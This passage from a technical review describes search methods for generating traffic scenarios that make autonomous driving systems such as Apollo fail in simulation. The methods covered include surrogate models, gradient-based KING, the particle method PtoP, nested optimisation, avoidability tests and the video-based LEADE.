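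*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to turn traffic laws into seeds, the scenarios from which the search starts. Its fuzzer then develops scenarios for related laws together, such as those on yellow and red lights, which both concern the area around a stop line. The fuzzer made Apollo break all ten laws tested, taking an average of 5.1 minutes per law. VioHawk, the best earlier tool, made it break nine, at 9.0 minutes per law.

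### Predicting a result before simulating it

Simulations take up most of the search budget, so it helps to skip those with predictable results. A surrogate model trained on earlier runs predicts the fitness of a new scenario in a fraction of a second. The search can then screen thousands of candidates and simulate only a few.

Knowing when to trust the prediction is difficult. Sorokin and colleagues included a surrogate-assisted search as a baseline in their SimFusion study of November 2026. This search places an interval around each prediction, based on the model's average error on test data. If the whole interval is on one side of the pass/fail threshold, the search accepts the prediction. Otherwise it runs the detailed simulator. With an average error of 2 metres, a predicted gap of 9 metres gives an interval from 7 to 11, so the search skips the simulation. A predicted gap of 1 metre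 gives an interval from −1 to 3, which includes the threshold of zero, so the search runs the simulation.

This saves the most time where the surrogate is confident, but a confident prediction can be wrong. With the imagined tracking fault between 31 and 34 metres, a surrogate trained only on safe runs at 30 and 35 metres will probably predict a comfortably safe run at 33, so the search will never run the simulation that would correct it.

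AutoFuzz, a tool from *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhong, Kaiser and Ray, 2021), applies a related idea. Its neural network predicts whether a scenario will cause a violation that differs from those already found. After each generation, the tool retrains the network on all runs so far, uses it to rank the new candidates and keeps the most promising. It also calculates which small changes to a weaker candidate would raise the predicted probability of a new kind of violation, and applies them before simulating it.

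In their main comparison, Zhong and colleagues tested AutoFuzz against AV-Fuzzer and several versions of NSGA-II, some with surrogate models. The methods searched for violations by a camera-based neural driving system in CARLA, using four logical scenarios, three with 26 parameters and one with 47. Most methods started from 500 earlier simulations and ran 700 more, and the researchers repeated each search six times. AutoFuzz found 10 to 39 percent more unique violations than the best baseline. On Apollo 6.0 in the SVL simulator, with 240 simulations per search, AutoFuzz found 76 unique violations on average and the best baseline found 51.

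### Following gradients

The methods so far treat the simulator as a black box and use only the scores it returns. If the simulator consists of differentiable formulas, a search can also calculate how each parameter affects the score. In the pedestrian example, the derivative of the gap with respect to speed is −*t* − *v*/*a*, which at 13 metres per second is about −2.4. An extra metre per second shrinks the gap by about 2.4 metres, while moving the pedestrian 1 metre closer shrinks it by 1 metre. A genetic algorithm would have to try both changes to compare their effects.

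In 2022, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues applied this to traffic in *KING*. They described every car's movement with a kinematic bicycle model, a set of simple equations that compute a vehicle's next position from its steering and acceleration. The search adjusts the steering and acceleration of the other cars at each of 80 time steps, or 640 numbers for four cars. After each simulation, it traces the distance between the ego vehicle and the nearest car back through the equations and changes all the numbers at once. It penalises scenarios in which the other cars leave the road or hit each other.

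The gradient calculation leaves out how the driving system would respond to a slightly different scene, although the next simulation does include that response. Including it in the gradient too made each step slower and gave slightly worse results within the same budget.

The experiment used 80 routes on four CARLA maps, with 180 seconds of computing per route on one graphics processor. The driving system was AIM-BEV, a neural planner that receives a correct map of the surroundings instead of sensor data. The table shows the share of routes on which three of the methods caused a collision. CMA-ES is an evolutionary algorithm that adapts the size and direction of its mutations during the search.

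| Other cars | Random search | CMA-ES | KING |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 67.5% | 86.3% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| All settings | 66.7% | 68.3% | 82.5% |

Gradients clearly improved the search, but black-box guidance hardly did. CMA-ES was less than 2 points better than random search overall, and worse with four cars. Hanselmann and colleagues explain that more cars make it harder to keep them all on the road and apart from each other. Random search was also almost as fast as KING on the easy routes. It took an average of 9.7 seconds of computing to reach collisions on half of the routes, against 7.8 for KING, so the gradients were most useful on the harder half.

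This kind of method does not need a fully differentiable simulator. KING also caused collisions on at least 80 percent of the routes when it attacked TransFuser, whose camera and lidar data came from CARLA's ordinary graphics engine. For both driving systems, a rule-based driver with complete knowledge of the scene failed to avoid a collision in about 20 percent of the scenarios.

Recent work has refined the approach without a clear, large gain in performance. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate 2 percent above KING's. With one other car, however, its method reaches 86.25 percent, the same figure that Hanselmann and colleagues had published for KING. Of the collisions it finds, 52 percent are of a single type out of ten, side collisions on curved roads. The paper also reports an entropy of 2.84 bits, which measures how evenly the collisions are spread over the types.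 With 52 percent in one of ten types, the entropy cannot exceed about 2.52 bits, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of collisions.

### Spreading the search with particles

Following a gradient leads to the nearest dangerous region, so many searches may end up in the same place. Particle methods move several points at once and make them repel each other so that they spread out. Liang and colleagues published one such method, PtoP, in July 2026.

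PtoP first chooses where the other road users start and then steers them during the run. Steering lets them adapt if the ego vehicle brakes early, which they cannot do when a genetic algorithm fixes every manoeuvre beforehand. *MARL-OT* (2025) addresses the same limitation with reinforcement learning, in which the other road users learn by trial and error which actions lead to violations. PtoP works with reinforcement learning or a gradient method modelled on KING.

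The starting positions come from two steps. The first, adaptive random testing, generates several random candidates and picks the one farthest from its nearest earlier scenario. For example, a tester may have already run the pedestrian scenario at 10 and 50 metres. If the new candidates are 15, 28 and 45 metres, their nearest earlier runs are 5, 18 and 5 metres away, so the method picks 28 metres.

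The second step, Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), moves the road users to more dangerous positions. A neural network, trained on earlier runs, estimates the danger of each position relative to the ego vehicle. SVGD treats each selected road user as a particle and moves particle *i* by

(1/*N*) Σⱼ [*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ) *τ* *s*ⱼ + *β* ∇*k*(*x*ⱼ, *x*ᵢ)],

where *N* is the number of particles, *s*ⱼ is the direction in which the estimated danger rises fastest at particle *j*, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *x*ⱼ. The weight *k* is close to 1 for neighbours and falls towards zero with distance. The first term pulls nearby particles together towards danger, and the second pushes them apart. The constants *τ* and *β* set the strength of the pull and the push. When Liang and colleagues set *τ* to 5 instead of 1, the particles collapsed into one region and road users piled up unrealistically.

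Since the particles are road users within one scenario, the push mainly keeps them from starting in the same spot. Variety between scenarios seems to come largely from the adaptive random step. Without it, the average distance between violating scenarios fell to about the same level as with a genetic algorithm.

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 in CARLA among 20 other road users. They gave each method 400 runs per map, which took about six hours, and repeated everything four times. The table shows the share of runs with a safety violation for three ways of choosing the starting positions, all followed by KING-style steering.

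| CARLA map | Random starts | Genetic algorithm | PtoP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 (small town) | 21.0% | 20.7% | 23.1% |
| Town04 (motorway) | 15.2% | 14.4% | 18.3% |
| Town07 (rural) | 26.1% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| Town10 (city) | 17.1% | 18.5% | 19.8% |

PtoP had the highest violation rate on every map, 2 to 4 percentage points above random starts. The headline improvement of "up to 27.68%" is relative. It compares PtoP's rate of 23.1% in Town01 with 18.1% for GARL, an earlier method that combines a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning. In four of the twelve comparisons with earlier methods, the difference in violation rate was not statistically significant. The genetic algorithm did no better than random starts on two of the four maps. Starting positions may matter less once something steers the road users towards the ego vehicle during the run.

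### When guidance beats random sampling

A guided search has an advantage when unsafe scenarios are rare and the fitness improves steadily as scenarios get closer to them. Both conditions hold in the two-generation example, where a faster car or a closer pedestrian always reduces the gap. They do not both hold for the imagined tracking fault between 31 and 34 metres. A car at 10 metres per second stops with 24 metres to spare if the pedestrian appears at 36 metres, and 23 if the pedestrian appears at 35. At 33 metres it does not brake at all. The fault does not affect the gap outside its range, so the genetic algorithm is not guided towards it and moves on towards faster cars, which would collide at 33 metres even without the fault.

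Random sampling does not favour any type of scenario in this way. About 8 percent of the scenarios in that example would reveal the tracking fault, so 50 random runs would have an almost 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. In the same number of runs, the guided search might find dozens of collisions, all caused by a fast car braking too late.

Real driving systems also have isolated failures. In one scenario from Zhong and colleagues, the ego vehicle turns right behind a car that hides a pedestrian. When the car ahead drives at 3 metres per second, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian too late and hits them. When the car ahead drives at 4 metres per second, the ego vehicle sees the pedestrian earlier, and at 2 the ego vehicle is slow enough to stop. A search that jumps from 4 metres per second to 2 would miss the collision. AV-Fuzzer missed this collision because its search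 was stuck on a different one, with the car ahead.

Near-copies accumulate in a genetic algorithm because, once a scenario causes a bad collision, selection favours it, elitism preserves it and crossover passes on its values, until most of the population resembles it. Zhong and colleagues measured this effect for left turns at a junction without traffic lights. In three of the baselines, only 42, 22 and 10 percent of the violating scenarios were unique. AutoFuzz and a version of NSGA-II both removed duplicates during the search, so 100 percent of their violating scenarios were unique.

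The definition of a unique violation can also change the size of the lead. In a separate test with 300 simulations, one stricter definition reduced AutoFuzz's count from 169 to 35 and its lead over the best baseline from 38 violations to 4.

The better evidence for guidance therefore comes from studies that exclude duplicates and compare against random sampling under equal conditions. *Dynasto* (2026) counted only valid, unique failures within a fixed budget. Its genetic algorithm found more of them than random search for both driving systems tested, with a large effect size. The advantage remained when each method chose only the starting conditions and reinforcement learning controlled the other car. Liang and colleagues found mixed results, but they counted every violation and used different driving systems and traffic. A genetic algorithm can thus be well worth the effort for one driving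 system and scenario space and add little for another. Determining which is the case requires a comparison with random sampling that uses the same encoding and budget.

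## Nested optimisation over the space of scenarios

Most of the searches described so far score a scenario from a single run, but some questions need more than one. For example, to learn whether a different setting of the driving system would have prevented a collision, a tester has to try other settings in the same scenario. Trying them systematically is itself a search, and nested optimisation runs this second search afresh for each scenario that the first search generates.

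### One search inside another

The outer search chooses *x*, usually a concrete scenario. For that *x*, the inner search chooses *y*, which may be a variation of the scenario or a setting of the driving system. It looks for the *y* that maximises its own fitness function *G*(*x*, *y*) and returns the best one it finds, *y*∗(*x*). The outer search tries to maximise

*F*(*x*, *y*∗(*x*)).

Under this definition, the outer search cannot score *x* until the inner search for that *x* has returned a result.

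The goal of the nested search depends on how *F* and *G* are related. If they are the same function, the goal is the same as in an ordinary search over all pairs (*x*, *y*), and nesting changes only how the search allocates its simulations. If *G* is −*F*, the inner search looks for the *y* that minimises *F*, and the outer search looks for an *x* for which this minimum is large. Searching for the pair with the highest *F* cannot replace this, because the same *x* may give a low *F* with a different *y*.

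In the pedestrian example, the car travels at 14 metres per second and needs 21 metres to stop. The pedestrian's distance is *x*, and *y* shifts the pedestrian by up to 2 metres in either direction. *F* = 21 − *x* − *y* is how many more metres the car needs to stop in time. If both layers maximise *F*, the search finds near misses worth exploring. The inner search moves the pedestrian 2 metres closer, so a scenario at 22 metres scores 1 because the car, which stops in time there, would hit the pedestrian at 20 metres. If the inner search minimises *F* instead, the search finds collisions that persist under variation. The inner search now moves the pedestrian 2 metres away, so a collision at 20 metres scores −1, because the shift prevents it, while one at 18 metres scores 1, because it happens whatever the shift.

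### Two searches without nesting

*From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two searches instead of nesting one inside the other. It defines a conflict as two vehicles approaching the same place within 3 seconds of each other. A genetic algorithm first searches for scenarios in which the ego vehicle has many conflicts, for example by making another car drive 1 metre per second faster so that it arrives at about the same time as the ego vehicle. After five iterations, a second search takes the scenario with the most conflicts and spends five iterations adjusting the speeds of the cars involved to turn a conflict into a collision. The cycle then repeats.

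The first search passes scenarios to the second but receives no score back. A scenario's score in the first search is therefore the same whether or not the second can turn it into a collision, so the first search may favour scenarios with a dozen harmless conflicts. A nested version would score every candidate by the worst outcome the second search could produce from it, which would require many more simulations.

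On a straight road, with Apollo 7.0 and 1,600 search steps, Chen and colleagues' staged search found an average of 11 types of collision, compared with 5 for AV-Fuzzer and 9 for MOSAT. Without the first stage, the average fell to 7 types, and the number of collisions fell from 310 to 197. The lead over MOSAT is the least certain of these differences, because the staged search was repeated only three times and found between 9 and 12 types.

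A search with several objectives on one level is not nested either, because it can score a scenario without running another search. NSGA-II, for example, may balance a small gap against a low speed, computing both from the same simulation run.

Co-evolution is easy to confuse with nesting because it evolves two populations that depend on each other. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoMEGA, which has one population of scenarios and one of changes to them, such as adding fog or a pedestrian. It runs a scenario with and without a change and checks a rule about how the driving should differ, such as that the car should slow down when visibility drops. The score for a pair of scenario and change measures how badly the driving system broke the rule, and each scenario or change also gets its own score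 for its contribution to such pairs.

The two populations evolve together, and neither search is nested inside the other. A scenario's score depends on the changes available at that moment, whereas a nested search would look for the worst change for that particular scenario. Co-evolution takes less computation, but it may discard a scenario before the change that would have exposed a fault has evolved. Both searches have the same goal, so a search over pairs can in principle find everything a nested search could. A later version, CoCoMagic, looks for scenarios in which an updated driving system behaves differently from its predecessor. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that CoCoMagic found up to 287 percent more distinct severe differences than the baseline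 searches.

### Searching around a near miss

AV-Fuzzer, a baseline in several experiments above, does run one search inside another. In *AV-FUZZER*, Li, Li and colleagues describe a scenario as a sequence of manoeuvres for each surrounding car, such as changing lane or accelerating to a given speed. A genetic algorithm minimises the smallest margin during the run between the available distance and the ego vehicle's stopping distance.

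When a promising scenario appears, the genetic algorithm pauses and a local fuzzer takes over:

1. The fuzzer fills a new population with copies of the promising scenario, the seed.
2. It mutates them for five generations, with the same fitness function but twice the usual mutation rate.
3. If it finds a more dangerous variant, this replaces the seed in the main population.
4. The genetic algorithm resumes.

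If the fitness stops improving, the tool restarts. It generates 1,000 random candidates and keeps those whose trajectories differ most from everything it has tried. Comparing trajectories needs no simulations, because the tool can project the other cars' trajectories from their manoeuvres.

AV-Fuzzer meets the strict definition only for the seeds. Their place in the population depends on what the inner search finds, while all other scenarios keep the score from their own run. Both layers use the same fitness function, so the nesting concentrates simulations around near misses. PAFOT follows the same pattern when it pauses to mutate a promising scenario more heavily.

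Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 on a motorway and in a city, with ten hours of simulation for each method in each setting. A run took 3.6 minutes on average, so ten hours allowed only about 167 runs. AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations in total, a method based on reinforcement learning found 5, and random manoeuvres produced 1. The local fuzzer ran on five seeds on the motorway and eight in the city. These counts match the number of violations found in each setting, which is consistent with each inner search producing one violation.

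Comparing AV-Fuzzer with and without its local fuzzer gives a more direct estimate of the local fuzzer's effect. The mean time to a violation differed by a factor of about 1.8, and it almost certainly rose when the local fuzzer was removed. The paper states that it fell, but lists this result among the reasons for AV-Fuzzer's speed. The estimate is based on few violations, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

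The inner search did less to increase the variety of violations. The 13 violations fell into five types, and another 180 hours added 46 violations but no new type. Later experiments show the same pattern. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, AV-Fuzzer caused 302 collisions, almost as many as their own method, but they covered fewer than half as many types. Many of AV-Fuzzer's collisions may also not be the driving system's fault, as the rerun by Huai and colleagues suggested. An inner search that exploits near misses is limited by the weaknesses of its fitness function, and it runs extra simulations on the scenarios that function wrongly favours.

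### Choosing numbers within a type of scenario

Another way to divide the work is to choose the type of scenario in one step and search for its numerical values in another. *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes its scenario types from 20 accident reports held by the US road safety agency NHTSA. In one, a car changes lane too close to a second car and hits it, and the second car swerves into a third.

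The language model GPT-4 first reduces the report to a list of the vehicles' initial actions and their interactions, then turns this list into a logical scenario in a formal language. Rules correct any implausible parameter ranges. The ego vehicle replaces the most passive vehicle in the accident, here the third car, so that the driving system has to respond to the others. A genetic algorithm then searches for parameter values, such as starting positions, target speeds and the timing of each manoeuvre. Its objectives are a small distance between the vehicles, frequent changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration, and variety among the scenarios.

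In the scenario derived from this report, one car moves towards a second car's lane and slows down. The second car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle reacts too late and hits it.

Tang and colleagues ran 1,400 simulations per method on Apollo 7.0 and averaged five repetitions:

| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
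| Random | 64 | 2 |

AV-Fuzzer worked on a straight road with two other cars, because it cannot easily vary the road or the number of vehicles. LeGEND could use any situation in its 20 reports. The comparison therefore shows the value of starting from many types of scenario, but it is weak evidence about which search chooses numerical values better. When Chen and colleagues reran LeGEND with 1,600 search steps, they found 110 collisions of 11 types, which is similar to the original result, so LeGEND's results seem reproducible.

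LeGEND is a sequence of steps rather than a nested search. It uses a fixed set of reports, and what the search finds for one report doesn't affect which comes next. It would be nested if an outer search chose or altered the descriptions based on the worst scenario the genetic algorithm found for each.

*ComOpT* (2021) comes closer to this. It keeps a queue of points at which a newly added car could collide with the ego vehicle, ordered by the pattern of behaviour each point represents. For each point, an inner optimisation adjusts the new car's starting distance so that the car reaches the point just before the ego vehicle. The two levels have separate tasks, but this method too is strictly nested only if the inner results affect which points the outer level tries next.

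### Searching for a way to avoid the collision

An inner search can also help decide whether a collision was avoidable. *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Calò, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) defines a collision as avoidable if the same driving system, with different settings, would have avoided it in the same scenario. With this definition, no expert needs to judge each collision. The paper tests an industrial path planner that generates possible paths, computes a weighted cost for each and chooses the path with the lowest cost. The settings are the weights used to compute that cost.

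Calò and colleagues compared two methods. The sequential one, based on industrial practice, first searches for a collision and then for planner weights that avoid it. The combined one searches for both at once. Each candidate in the combined search consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights (Calò, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*). The search has two objectives, which are to maximise how much more dangerous the run is with the original weights than with the alternative ones, and to change the weights as little as possible.

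In the pedestrian example, suppose the driving system waits for several detections in a row before it brakes, and a setting can shorten its reaction time from 0.5 seconds to 0.45, 0.4, 0.35, 0.3 or 0.25. At 14 metres per second, the shortest reaction time reduces the stopping distance from 21 metres to 17.5. The table measures danger by the speed at which the car hits the pedestrian.

| Pedestrian appears at | Impact speed, 0.5 s | Impact speed, 0.25 s | Difference |
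|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 14.0 m/s | 13.2 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 10 m | 12.4 m/s | 10.2 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| 17 m | 7.5 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 4.8 m/s |
| 18 m | 6.5 m/s | stops in time | 6.5 m/s |
| 20 m | 3.7 m/s | stops in time | 3.7 m/s |
| 25 m | stops in time | stops in time | 0 |

A sequential search first looks for the worst collision, so it moves the pedestrian as close as possible. This leads to a scenario like the one at 5 metres, where its second search finds no setting that avoids the collision. The combined search maximises the last column, which is largest where the collision only just becomes avoidable. Its second objective also favours scenarios that need a smaller change. For example, a reaction time of 0.4 seconds is enough at 20 metres, while only the fastest setting works at 18 metres.

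In experiments by Calò and colleagues, the combined search also found more avoidable collisions than the sequential search. It found some even where the sequential search found none, because the first stage of the sequential search could settle on collisions too severe for any weights to prevent.

The combined search can look through pairs of scenario and setting without nesting, because one successful setting proves that a collision is avoidable. Proving that a collision is unavoidable would require ruling out every setting. Similarly, no limited number of harmful variations can prove persistence, since a single harmless one would refute it.

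An alternative setting may also prevent only the collision it was found for. In the pedestrian example, a reaction time of 0.4 seconds prevents the collision at 20 metres but not the one at 19. Calò and colleagues therefore developed a second method, in which each candidate combines several scenarios with one set of weights that should prevent the collisions in all of them. In the example, this method would lead to a reaction time of 0.25 seconds, which prevents the collisions at 18, 19 and 20 metres.

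Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that the definition depends on one planner's weights and assumes that bad settings cause the collisions. For example, in the imagined tracking fault, the software loses track of a pedestrian 33 metres ahead. No reaction time would prevent the collision, so the definition classifies it as unavoidable, even though any attentive driver would have stopped.

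They replace the inner search with a fixed model of a careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to judge a hazard after noticing it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In the pedestrian example, if this driver has the same brakes and notices the pedestrian instantly, the car travels 16.1 metres before braking and 14 while braking, so it needs 30.1 metres to stop. The driver would avoid the collision at 33 metres but not the one at 20. Each collision therefore counts as avoidable under only one of the two definitions. The inner search tests whether the existing software could do better with other settings, while the driver model tests whether it falls short of a careful human.

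A fixed driver model also requires only one extra calculation per scenario. Tran and colleagues used one to test Autoware with oncoming cars that make a U-turn or swerve out of their lane, and found collisions that the model's careful driver would have avoided. Other methods compute safe manoeuvres instead of using a fixed driver model. Wang et al. (2023) use a logic solver to find a collision-free manoeuvre for the scenario in which the tested vehicle crashed. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, generates a set of possible driving paths and identifies the safe ones.

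In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) run a separate inner search for each collision. They rewind the simulation by the ego vehicle's minimum reaction time, change the planner's parameters and resume the run, with the other cars able to react to the new behaviour. They count a collision as avoidable if some set of parameters avoids it. For planners without adjustable parameters, they substitute a driver trained to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk of a collision.

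The rewind keeps the new run close to the original, but it can change whether a collision is judged avoidable. In the collision at 20 metres, the car is already braking half a second before impact. It is 2.7 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 7.2 metres per second, so it would have to brake at about 9.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, but its brakes can manage only 7. A half-second rewind would therefore make the collision look unavoidable by braking, even though reacting a tenth of a second earlier would have prevented it. The inner search here also classifies collisions rather than steering the search for new scenarios, so this is not nested optimisation in the strict sense either.

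### What nesting costs

The simulations multiply. Suppose the outer search tries 100 scenarios, the inner search tries 20 variations of each, and every variation needs 5 reruns because the same scenario can end differently. At 30 seconds per run, the total is

100 × 20 × 5 = 10,000 simulations, or about 83 hours.

Thirty seconds per simulation is realistic, as LeGEND's 1,400 simulations took just over 12 hours, or about 31 seconds each. At AV-Fuzzer's 3.6 minutes per run, the same 10,000 simulations would take 600 hours, or 25 days. A search without an inner layer could use them to try 2,000 scenarios five times each, which is 20 times as many scenarios as the nested search tries.

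Parallel computing shortens the wait without reducing the number of simulations. If the inner search picks its 20 variations in advance, all 100 runs for one outer scenario can run at the same time. If it picks each variation based on the previous one, only the 5 reruns of each variation can run at the same time.

Running the inner search only after a violation saves the most simulation time. The tester first runs each of the 100 scenarios 5 times, which takes 500 simulations. If 10 scenarios produce a violation, the inner searches add 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 simulations, for a total of 1,500, or 12.5 hours. The saving shrinks as violations become more common. If 81 percent of the scenarios end in a collision, as in the PAFOT experiment, the total is 8,600 simulations, or almost 72 hours.

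Starting the inner search only after a violation has been found suits questions that arise only then. Nishiyama and colleagues do this to check whether the violation was avoidable. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents LEADE, a two-layer method that does it to test whether a violation persists when the other road users move differently. This approach does not suit a local search like AV-Fuzzer's, which is meant to turn near misses into violations and so has to start before a violation occurs.

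Stopping the inner search early saves more simulations. A search for a way to avoid a collision can end at the first setting that works. If a quarter of the settings work, random trials find one after about four attempts on average, but an unavoidable collision always uses all 20 trials. A test of whether a violation persists can stop at the first harmless variation, so the violations that do persist take the most simulations.

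When one layer maximises a function that the other minimises, the outer search can also stop an inner search early, once the scenario can no longer be the best. Suppose that, in the best scenario so far, the car's shortfall is at least 1 metre in every variation. If the third variation of a new scenario reduces the shortfall to 0.5 metres, the new scenario cannot beat the best one, and the search can skip the other 17 variations. This does not work when both layers maximise the same function, because any untried variation might be the most dangerous one yet.

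### When the inner search stops too soon

In practice, the inner search seldom finds the true *y*∗(*x*). It returns the best *y* it found within its budget, and the outer search treats this as the answer. This biases the result in a known direction. If stopped too soon, a local fuzzer makes a scenario's surroundings look safer than they are, a search for alternative settings makes an avoidable collision look unavoidable, and a test of persistence makes a violation look more persistent than it is.

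The outer search can amplify the error, because it selects the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake. Suppose it has found 100 violations, each of which disappears in 10 percent of its variations. The chance that a violation occurs in all of 20 random variations is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Around 12 of the 100 violations will therefore appear to persist under every variation, and an outer search that rewards persistence will rank those highest. Reducing the chance to below 1 percent takes 44 variations per violation, more than twice as many.

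The error can also vary between scenarios. In the pedestrian example, four of the five alternative reaction times prevent the collision at 20 metres, but only one does at 18 metres. If the inner search tries two different reaction times at random, it always finds one that works at 20 metres, but at 18 metres it misses the only one 60 percent of the time. An outer search that rewards avoidable collisions would then favour milder ones, although the collision at 18 metres is just as avoidable and more severe.

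A tester can use short inner searches to rank the scenarios and a longer one to check the few that rank highest. Checking five scenarios with 100 new variations each and 5 runs per variation takes 2,500 simulations, or about 21 hours at 30 seconds per run. A violation that disappears in 10 percent of its variations would have less than one chance in 30,000 of passing all 100. The variations have to be new because the tester used the old ones to choose the five scenarios.

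## LEADE: a two-layer search that starts from accident-free traffic videos

LEADE, the two-layer method by Tian and colleagues, starts from recordings of ordinary, accident-free driving. A multimodal AI model, which accepts images as well as text, turns each recording into a simulated scenario. The outer layer changes the scenario to make the driving system act differently from the human in the recording, in the hope that the system will also break a safety requirement. The inner layer then varies the other road users' trajectories around each violation the outer layer finds.

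*A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists LEADE as a 2025 paper with a longer title that ends in "from non-accident traffic videos". The same lead researcher has since used the name LEADE for a different method. That method, described in *基于路网建模的自动驾驶关键场景生成与自适应演化方法* (田, 2026), builds scenarios from a tester's requirements and a model of the road network, and searches them with an adaptive genetic algorithm.

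### Why start from traffic without accidents

Many testers rebuild real accidents in a simulator, as LeGEND does with accident reports. Tian and colleagues object that many of these accidents cause no violation when a driving system is in control, because software and people drive differently. For example, if a driver hits the car ahead while looking at a phone, that doesn't mean the situation is hard for software. Software may also fail at something people manage every day, such as waiting for the second of two oncoming cars before turning left.

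Ordinary traffic is also much easier to record than accidents. Tian and colleagues used the HRI Driving Dataset, 104 hours of safe driving in San Francisco filmed from the car, though elsewhere they name a different dataset, Honda Scenes, with 80 hours. Each recording shows one safe way to handle the situation. If the driving system crashes in the same situation, this is some evidence that a better driver would have avoided the collision.

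The evidence gets weaker the more the search changes the scenario. Suppose a human turns left in 4 seconds while an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. The oncoming car needs 6 seconds to arrive, so the human has 2 seconds to spare. If the search moves that car to 35 metres, it arrives after 3.5 seconds, and the same turn would end in a collision. A sensible human would wait, but the recording does not show this.

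Other recent methods also start from everyday traffic. *Any2Critical* combines it with a database of NHTSA accident records and reports an average collision rate of 89.69 percent. *TrafficAlign* (2026) builds scenarios from driving videos, checks that they are valid, and trains language models on them to generate more. Further training the tested driving models on the generated scenarios reduced the average collision rate by up to 36.1 percent.

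Tian and colleagues gave every method in their comparison the same accident-free videos, so the comparison does not test whether such videos are a better source than accidents. Testing that would require running the same search from both sources.

### From a video to a simulated scenario

LEADE first reduces each video to its key frames, those in which the motion changes noticeably, for instance because a car starts to brake. It gives these frames to GPT-4 and asks for the type of road, the behaviour of the car that made the recording, and the positions and behaviour of everyone else. A language-processing tool then converts the answer into an abstract scenario. In one of the paper's examples, set at an intersection, the abstract scenario contains three road users:

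| Road user | Position relative to the ego vehicle | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle | – | Changes lane, turns right |
| Truck | Ahead on the left | Follows its lane, crosses |
| Pedestrian | On the right, at a right angle | Stands, crosses |

The next task is to turn this description into a program that the simulator can run:

1. LEADE selects a road of the right type from the simulator's map and looks up the direction and length of its lanes.
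2. GPT-4 chooses a starting position and a destination that require the ego vehicle to perform the described manoeuvre.
3. It divides the road into areas relative to the ego vehicle, such as "ahead on the left".
4. It writes a trajectory for each of the other road users, as a list of waypoints with positions and speeds.
5. It fills in a template for the oracle, which checks for collisions, for a safe distance and for arrival in time.

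The prompts include examples for the model to follow, such as the waypoints of a car that stays in its lane and speeds up.

LEADE then checks whether the scenario is feasible. Vehicles must drive in the direction of their lane, start at least 5 metres apart and keep to the speed limit, and their waypoints must be in a consistent order. If a trajectory breaks one of these rules, GPT-4 generates the scenario again.

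Four of the researchers checked the results for 100 videos by hand to measure the accuracy of the descriptions, and a fifth helped settle disagreements. They compared LEADE with a variant that uses one frame per second instead of key frames, and with M-CPS, an earlier tool that extracts scenarios from accident videos.

| Part of the description | LEADE | One frame per second | M-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|
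| Road | 97% | 76% | 89% |
| Task of the ego vehicle | 96% | 73% | 84% |
| Other road users | 92.1% | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Relative positions | 86.1% | 54.2% | 58.3% |

LEADE is clearly the most accurate, but its errors accumulate across the elements of a description. If errors occur independently, a description with one element of each kind is entirely correct in about 74 percent of cases, and less often when there are several road users. Any error makes the simulated situation differ from the one the human handled, so the human's drive is no longer a fair comparison.

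The second step, which turns abstract scenarios into concrete ones, worked in 95.5 percent of cases on straight roads, 91.4 percent at intersections and 90 percent at T-junctions. These percentages fit samples of 45, 35 and 20 scenarios, which would make 93 correct out of 100. By the same calculation, CRISCO, an older tool that relies on hundreds of hand-written constraints, converted 87 correctly. GPT-4 without the step-by-step prompts converted only 43, so the prompts make a large difference. LEADE's lead over CRISCO is small enough to be due to chance, but LEADE does not need the constraints.

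### The outer layer: driving differently from the human

The outer layer looks for scenarios that differ in detail from the video but in which every participant does the same things. Tian and colleagues call these scenarios semantically equivalent to the one in the video. For example, a car that crossed the intersection in the video must still cross it, but it may arrive faster or start further back.

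To create a new scenario, LEADE applies Gaussian mutation to the types, positions and speeds of the other road users. For a number such as speed, it adds a random amount from a bell-shaped distribution, so most changes are small. If the standard deviation were 1 metre per second, about two thirds of the changes would be smaller than that.

LEADE then checks that the new trajectories still show the same behaviour. For a change to the left lane, for example, the car must end up in a lane of the same road that is to the left of the first and has the same direction of travel. The intermediate points must lie between the start and the end, and the car must point to the left while it moves across. After each simulation, LEADE uses similar rules to translate the ego vehicle's recorded drive into a sequence of actions.

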